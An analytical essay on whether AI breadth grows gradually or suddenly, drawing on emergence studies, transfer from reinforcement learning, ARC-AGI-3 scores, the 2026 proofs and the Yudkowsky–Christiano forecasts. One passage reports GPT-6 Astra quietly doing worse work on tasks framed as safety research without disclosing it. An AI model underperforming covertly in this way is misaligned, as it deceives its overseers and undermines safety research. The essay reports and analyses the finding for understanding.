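The clearest remaining jumps happen while a single network is training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 networks of the type used in language models. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every network with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Researchers link this change to induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that the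 timing does not depend on network size.

This change is probably the best example in AI of Yudkowsky's missing gear, because using earlier text is part of how a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. But the change comes very early. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a change at 2.5 to 5 billion would fall within the first 2% of its training. It also happens in two-layer networks that can do very little. A network can therefore go through a sudden change in how it learns and still be far short of humanlike breadth, with most of the growth in its abilities still to come.

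Other jumps depend partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, and the division remained when the researchers used a smooth measure of error. No network below a minimum size succeeded, and above that size the proportion that succeeded rose gradually.

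A developer who trains one network at each size may therefore see a real jump, while someone who trained hundreds at each size would see a rising probability of success. This fits Christiano's claim that sudden improvements can happen in a single training run but not across the whole field. That claim is less reassuring if only a few companies can afford the largest runs, because each run is then a large part of the field.

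Zhao and colleagues argue that scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, jump mainly when a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form. They reset part of a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to give valid answers and others scored near zero. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 copies did about as well as guessing or better. A model that learns this one skill can therefore seem to gain knowledge of many subjects at once, even if it had learned much of it earlier.

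Model size may also be the wrong quantity to plot abilities against. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal by Du and colleagues to define emergence by how accurately a model predicts text. In their results, models do no better than chance on some tasks until their prediction error falls below a threshold. This relationship would help developers predict new abilities, though Berti and colleagues warn that it can break down when tasks differ greatly from the training data.

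Even if every ability appeared suddenly, breadth could grow gradually. The abilities in Wei and colleagues' list first appeared at between about 9 × 10¹⁹ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, a roughly 28,000-fold range. A model that gains hundreds of skills at different points in that range becomes broader in many small steps. A large jump in breadth would require many skills to depend on one part that arrived late.

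### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The strongest recent evidence for a fast increase in breadth comes from a test of learning. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small puzzle games in which a person or an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, without being told either. People could solve every game. The best AI model at the launch scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

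By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8% the fair comparison. Astra reached 99.9% with software that let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with that software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

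Part of this jump comes from measurement. The score for each completed level is the square of the human number of actions divided by the AI's number, up to a maximum of 100%. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs the same number gets 100%. Steady gains in efficiency would therefore look abrupt near the human level. Scores also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so the original score understated how well Sol could play.

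But measurement does not explain all of the progress. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game, though it had expected them to need many more actions. Progress seems to come from understanding more games, which is a gain in breadth within this type of task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 97.1% with software that people had written for a known game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

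ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months is still strong evidence against the view that every kind of breadth grows slowly. It does not show that all kinds grow together, since Astra's results on office work changed much less over the same period.

### Training in one field and improving in another

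Christiano expects smooth progress where developers select for what they want, while Ngo thinks breadth may be a side effect of training on tasks that are easy to measure. Researchers have tested this by training a model in one field and measuring its performance in others. Most use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

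In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and another learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. The researchers then gave each copy four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine), and four of other abilities, such as following instructions. The table shows average scores.

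| Type of test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Other abilities | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model better at a range of tasks it had not been trained on, while training by imitation made it much worse at tests that need less reasoning. Among more than 20 other models, those trained by reinforcement learning also carried their gains over to other tasks more reliably. The average gain on reasoning tests outside mathematics calls for some caution, because over half of it comes from one planning test, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average rises from about 37% to 46%.

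How much training in one field improves another also depends on how similar the fields are and which one the model trains on. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a smaller Qwen model in any of four fields raised its score on a mathematics test by about 20 percentage points. Its science improved less readily, and its skill at logic problems and puzzles hardly improved unless it trained on those directly. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to choose the best of several proposed solutions. Training on mathematics also improved their choices in coding, but training on coding helped much less with mathematics.

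A newer and larger model showed a similar difference. *ROSS* (2026) describes a way to retrain a model on selected parts of its own solutions. Retraining on mathematics raised the model's scores on every coding and instruction-following test in the paper. Retraining on code lowered one mathematics score by 1.8 points and raised two others by 1.6 and 2.7.

Some of these gains probably come from abilities the model already had. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat improves mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics does. Chat contains little new mathematics, so the training must mostly help the model use what it had already learned from text. Training on mathematics did not bring a similar gain in chat. To do well on open-ended requests, the models needed rewards from another network that judged the quality of their answers. Rewards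 from a simple check for correctness soon stopped helping.

The largest recent test of practical work found a similar pattern. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks with Kimi K2.7 Code, another Chinese model. The model improved by between 4.7 and 20 points on all six outside tests, four of which appeared only after the researchers had collected the training tasks. It also completed five of 20 projects that take several hours, up from one before training, although it had never trained on projects of that kind. The researchers conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge, and that it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

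These experiments suggest that developers get breadth both by aiming for it and as a by-product. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict words, but chose text on a very wide range of subjects. Later training on mathematics and code extended some of the resulting abilities to neighbouring fields. Reinforcement learning alone left AlphaZero's networks narrow, so the breadth of the text used before reinforcement learning seems to matter a great deal.

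The side effects are also modest, as Christiano would expect. None of these experiments greatly widened a model's range of abilities. However, most used small models and short training runs, so they cannot rule out larger side effects in the most expensive runs.

Developers have begun to aim at transfer directly. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares training environments by how much they help AI agents in fields they have not seen. Training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing game, prepared agents for simulated science experiments better than training on a more realistic household simulation did. Environments that required agents to track more information and plan more generally worked better than those that merely resembled the final task. If developers measure and select for breadth in this way, Christiano's argument implies that breadth will grow more smoothly. The unfamiliar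 games fit this prediction poorly, because scores rose very quickly even though there was a public measure and a large prize.

### Whether one factor explains the scores

If training improves many skills together, models that do well on one test should do well on others. Several researchers have therefore looked in AI models for a counterpart to *g*, the general factor that accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's test scores.

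In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined 19 models with complete scores on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation in their scores. This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything, but the factor still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variance that one factor explains is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With five tests and Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71 after removing the trend, the share is 77%. If the five tests were uncorrelated, it would still be 20%.

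Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. It also describes a study of 29 models that found separate but related factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

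The factor is good evidence that developers have rarely improved one of these abilities without improving the rest, but, like *g* in animals, it shows little about how broad any individual is. Most models also learn from much the same text, and their developers try to do well on the same tests.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has begun to weaken as models specialise in reasoning and use tools. The factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contains only four models, so the drop is at most weak evidence of specialisation.

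### Comparing models with people

A better way to measure breadth is to list the abilities people have and test a model on each one. *A Definition of AGI* does this with ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a score of 100 would match a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
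| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored above zero on six abilities and GPT-5 on nine, so the later model was broader as well as stronger. Part of the increase must have been deliberate, because a model does not learn to understand speech from written text alone. Neither model could store new long-term memories, which a person needs to do to learn almost any job. By this measure, GPT-5 was clearly a partly general system.

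The total can hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so great strength in one should not make up for failure in another. An ordinary average gives GPT-5 57%. A geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives it zero because its memory score is zero. The ordinary average is more useful for tracking progress. The geometric average is closer to the idea of humanlike breadth, but it stays at zero until every score is above zero. A developer who watched only the geometric average would see a sudden jump after a long series of gradual gains.

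*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests of ten mental faculties. A system could score above the median person in some faculties, above the median in all of them, or in the top 1% in all of them. The paper's three example profiles are of hypothetical systems. Comparing scores for each faculty would show more clearly than a single total whether a model's breadth is approaching a person's, but researchers would have to update the comparison for each new model.

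### The order in which the systems appeared

AI systems have so far progressed from narrow to partly general to broader. Twenty-two years passed between Deep Blue's victory and GPT-2, and another seven and a half between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra. Many partly general models came out in that second period, and people used them widely. This history is much stronger evidence than human evolution is that partly general AI tends to come before AI as general as humans.

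The largest qualitative change was probably the move from systems that learned one game to models that learned from text on every subject. This did not immediately produce humanlike ability. GPT-2 was worse than specialised programs at most of what it could do, as Christiano expected of early general systems. Breadth has since grown unevenly, with long periods of broad improvement and occasional leaps, such as the one on unfamiliar games.

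This order does not depend on whether Astra is already an AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society replies that neither man specified a test and that no test is generally accepted. If Huang and Brockman are right, partly general systems existed for several years before AGI. Otherwise, the final step is still to come, and we cannot tell from the earlier steps how large it will be.

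The record gives less support to the claim that AI must be partly general before it is as general as humans. Developers built partly general systems because text was plentiful and because language models became useful long before they were as general as people. They would have built the same sequence of systems if a more direct method existed and nobody had found it.

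## Whether today's models are the partly general predecessors

Today's language models came before any undisputed AGI and are much broader than Deep Blue. People who hold the gradual view say these models are the intermediate systems they predicted. Those who hold the sudden view answer that a fully general system may work quite differently, so language models may come before it without developing into it, as airships came before aeroplanes.

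### One line of development or two

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. Yudkowsky had described it as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo replied that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum. To store more and more patterns, a network has to represent what they have in common and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world.

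Arithmetic shows how this could happen. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a network could memorise them all. There are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, so a network that gets most of those right must have learned something close to the rule. GPT-3 got 9% of five-digit sums right, which suggests that it had only partly learned the rule.

Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models succeeded, so his account deserves less credit than a prediction would. Yudkowsky replied that the spectrum could exist even if GPT-like networks could not reach its far end. Earlier network designs had struggled to learn deep patterns, and the transformer, the design behind language models, might also stop short of human depth.

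Ruthenis argued for two separate lines of development in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). In this account, worries about AGI come from the example of humans, who can plan in private, deceive others and reshape the world to suit their goals. Ruthenis agreed with researchers who found no sign of such planning in language models, but concluded that these models were therefore not the kind of system people had worried about. Ruthenis compared studying them to studying gorilla brains, which would not show how to win a moral argument with a person even though gorillas and humans are both intelligent.

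On this account, language models are safe because they are not fully general, and they would stay safe even if they were a thousand times larger. Ruthenis expected developers to remove the limitation eventually, perhaps with a change so small that they would still think of the result as a language model. They might then not notice that their earlier evidence of safety no longer applied.

One commenter thought "nearly no data" was overstated, because researchers could learn a good deal from careful experiments on current models. The commenter also saw about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while doing all its complex planning in written reasoning that people could read. Others thought this more likely, because writing out intermediate steps lets a network solve problems it cannot solve in one pass. Ruthenis conceded that the title might be inaccurate but maintained the main point,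 that an AGI may not share the limits of current models.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the claim in the title. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on a set of coding tasks presented as capabilities research, but only about 10% when the tasks were presented as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so this may not be the deliberate plotting Ruthenis had in mind. But it is the general sort of hidden failure people feared from AGI, and developers can now study it in a partly general system.

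Today's models could also be related to AGI without being its direct predecessors. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) compares AI methods to a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, transformers from 2017 and chatbots from 2022. An AGI that was not a language model would probably still use neural networks and deep learning, and so would share a fairly recent ancestor with today's models.

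The essay also uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law to estimate how soon a new method could arrive. If the last comparable advance came *T* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). This gives a 25% chance that the next advance comes within *T*/3 years. For an advance as big as the transformer, *T* is nine, so that period is three years. For one as big as deep learning, the period is a little over five years. The rule is crude, but it shows that needing a new method does not by itself put AGI far in the future.

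A new method might also start from a high level. Developers have little reason to risk money on one while larger language models keep improving, so according to the essay, they will probably switch only when that progress stops. They could then give the new method all their computing power at once, and it would continue from about where language models had stopped. Byrnes, by contrast, expects a brain-like method to overtake language models with little warning. In either case, experience with language models would be only partly relevant to the new system, but in the essay's scenario people would at least be used to AI of nearly the same ability.

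### The abilities that may be missing

People who think current models are a separate line usually point to something these models cannot do. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists planning at several levels, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability, and concludes that language models have made no progress on any of them. Results from 2026 contradict that conclusion for at least some of these problems.

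Continual learning is probably the best candidate for a missing part. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models stop changing when their developers release them, whereas a new employee learns from each week's mistakes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares language models with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, while the neocortex learns slowly, much as an artificial network does. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus, and many researchers consider this a major obstacle to truly general AI.

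Developers work around the problem by giving models notes, searchable records and room for very long prompts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that this could be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. It also says that this might not be enough, because a prompt can hold only so much and the right information is hard to retrieve from a large store.

The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show how much such memory can help. Under the standard conditions, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, not its private reasoning from earlier moves. The table combines scores from ARC Prize with scores that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

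| Model | Standard conditions | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under standard conditions, 81.2%. The large gains from keeping earlier reasoning suggest that much of the remaining weakness was in memory rather than in working out the rules. According to Faisal, the team that won first place for a research paper let a model use code to search a full record of what it had seen and done.

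This is good evidence that a model can learn within one game without changing its network, but weak evidence that it can learn a job, which takes months and involves far more than fits in a prompt. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still thinks that missing learning abilities hold current models back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it totally wrong to think that GPT-6 could automate all office work.

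AI systems have quickly become better at learning from few examples. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a system must infer a rule from a handful of examples. The best score in its annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used openly available models with no internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from Chen's team. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

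But a system can need few examples of a new puzzle because it has seen an enormous amount of other data. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day would take in about 365 million words in 20 years. GPT-3 trained on several hundred times as much text. This comparison leaves out the advantage people inherit from evolution, but current models still seem to need far more experience than people do to become broadly capable.

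The evidence on how well today's models handle unfamiliar settings is mixed. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra turned what it saw into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This resembles what Ruthenis considers the core of general intelligence, the ability to build a model of a new situation and plan with it. Everyday requests are less clearly defined, and Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often cannot work out what the user wanted. One reviewer's experience is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, but the games could not have revealed this weakness because each has a definite goal.

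Long tasks depend heavily on reliability. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish a task of 100 steps 37% of the time and a task of 1,000 steps almost never. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, those chances become 90% and 37%. In comments on the 2021 exchange, Carl Shulman suggested that fewer errors per step could bring disproportionate gains in programming, engineering and management. AI could then become able to do many jobs at about the same time, and it would seem to broaden suddenly although it was only making fewer errors.

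Current models can complete very long tasks when a computer can check each part of the work. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that first ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. Much smaller creative works remain harder. *Hurtling through 2026*, which scores some forecasts halfway through the year, judges that no AI could yet write a ten-hour text adventure from a one-paragraph request and match the quality of an admired existing game.

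These results suggest that current models have some ability to learn from few examples and to handle unfamiliar situations. Both abilities work best when the task is short or easy to check, as the gradual view predicts. Continual learning fits the sudden view better, because notes may be a substitute for it rather than an early version of it. If developers found a way for models to keep learning safely from their daily work, the models' breadth could increase quickly.

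### What the mathematical proofs show

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI released nine more papers the next day. One proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 2.25, which settled a question from 1969.

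These proofs show great depth, since each required a long chain of reasoning that the best specialists had failed to find over decades. They also count against Ruthenis's prediction that language models would do nothing "really interesting", such as inventing whole new fields without help. The Riemann proof is not a clear case of a model working alone, however, because Alpöge took part in it. The nearest thing to a new field may be a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. According to Root.cz, many of the November results rest on this framework, so it is a general method for solving old problems rather than a collection of separate tricks.

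They show much less about breadth. Mathematics is unusually well suited to training models because a computer can check a formal proof immediately. A sales plan or a medical trial gives slower and less certain feedback. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* observed that skills that seem to need general intelligence in people have often turned out not to need it. Chess was an early example, and research mathematics may be another.

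But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude and OpenAI's models come from a line of systems that also write software, answer medical questions and play unfamiliar games. This is what we should expect on the gradual view, in which partly general systems pass people in one field after another while remaining worse in others. It is also compatible with the sudden view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He considered it a different order of problem from designing molecular machines that could be built with the help of proteins. So the proofs count strongly against Ruthenis's low opinion of language models, but hardly at all against Yudkowsky's version of the sudden view.

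### What the forecasters got right

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a question on which their theories gave different answers. They settled on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for the world's best school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. The table lists these forecasts with others from the debate.

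| Forecast | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins IMO gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky (at least 16%), Christiano (8%) | Happened in July 2025 |
| An AI solves the hardest IMO problem by 2025 | Christiano (4%) | The gold-winning systems failed to solve it |
| AI far from general surpasses people at proofs, programming, many office jobs and much of science | Ngo | Largely true of proofs, less so of office work |
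| Language models do not invent new fields by themselves | Ruthenis | In doubt after the 2026 proofs |
| World output doubles within four years before it doubles within one | Christiano | Neither has happened |

Google and OpenAI announced in July 2025 that their models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. The result should move opinion only a little. Gold was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's theory as under Christiano's, so someone who had given the two theories equal weight should now give Yudkowsky's about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the weight on Christiano's theory would have risen to only 52%.

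Even the move to 67% is probably too large, because the forecasts did not follow closely from the theories. Christiano wrote in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in automatic theorem proving, so the bet did not test his claims about smooth progress in crowded fields or investment in valuable industries. However, he did say that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on gradually making models larger.

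The contest also turned out to be a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a coach's difficulty ratings, in which an easy problem scores 5 and an extremely hard one 50. The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or below, and the one they failed was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 the year before. An AI could therefore have won gold by being more reliable than earlier systems, without being able to solve harder problems.

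The kind of system that won the gold medal is more informative than the medal itself. Christiano had thought the most likely winner was a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI used a general-purpose language model, which worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the human contestants did. This is some evidence for Ngo's idea that broad pattern-learning deepens into reasoning. OpenAI also said its new techniques helped with tasks whose results are hard to verify, but a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* objected that proofs are not a good example of such tasks.

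Christiano later wrote, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. In 2021 he had at first thought that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, which he put down to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own area. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The one problem the models failed to solve in 2025 was of this kind.

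His views on timing have changed much more. In early 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. By November 2026, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he saw a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking as a private citizen. A forecaster can correctly predict that partly general systems will come first and still badly misjudge how long they will last.

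The larger disagreements are still hard to score. Yudkowsky pointed out that several of Christiano's predictions, such as a doubling of the world economy within four years, seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found none that would settle the disagreement in time. Because Yudkowsky's theory rules out so little before the decisive moment, ordinary progress that fits the theory is little evidence for it.

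### AI that speeds up AI research

The intermediate stage could become much shorter without disappearing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the pace of AI progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using some of the company's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

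To illustrate such a change, suppose humanlike breadth is four years away at the old pace, and developers release a new generation of models for every six months' worth of progress, which makes eight more generations. At twice the pace, they would all arrive within two years. If the pace also kept doubling every year, they would arrive within about 15 months, and the last would come less than six weeks after the one before. The number of intermediate systems would be the same, but nobody would have time to study the later ones properly.

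METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on the abilities that current models lack most. Researchers do not yet know how to specify continual learning well enough for a machine to check every attempt. AI could still help them find a new learning method sooner. Faster research would then support the sudden view, because language models would help build a different kind of system, and developers might improve it too quickly for its early versions to matter.

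Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's report. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* (2026) that the baseline scenario of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, now had AI research becoming self-accelerating in 2027. Mowshowitz took the risk seriously but thought people had changed their minds too much, partly because they had changed them too little before. The systems themselves had improved more steadily than opinions about them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as having become slightly more useful every month for years, through several swings between excitement and disappointment.

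### Observations that would count for each side

New forecasts for 2027 offer a better test than the IMO did. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts before 2029 at over 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expected that by then AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for full automation was 2040. If Erdil is right, partly general systems will exist for about two decades. If Kokotajlo is right, the partly general stage will have been short, but that alone would not show that the final system was of a different kind.

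The next ARC test could help answer that question. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. If scores started low and rose over several releases of the same family of models, that would support the gradual view, especially if the models also got better at office work and at learning from experience. If language models stayed near zero through several large increases in computing power, and a system with a new learning method then passed them within months, that would strongly support the sudden view. The scoring would have to give credit for partial success, or steady progress could look like a jump.

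Continual learning should be tested separately. Developers could place a model in an unfamiliar job for three months, alongside a person of similar experience, and measure how much each improves. If successive models close part of the gap with the person each year by keeping better notes, then note-taking is an early form of continual learning. If better notes stop helping and only a redesigned network can learn the job, then Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right that today's models lack something important.

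The most useful evidence for safety would come from comparing failures across designs. When researchers find a fault in a language model, such as Astra's poor work on safety research, they can record its cause and which remedies worked, then try those remedies on the first capable system that learns in a new way. If most of them still work, language models will have been predecessors in the sense that matters most to developers. If most of them fail at once, Ruthenis will have been right to warn that the switch from one kind of system to another is easy to miss.
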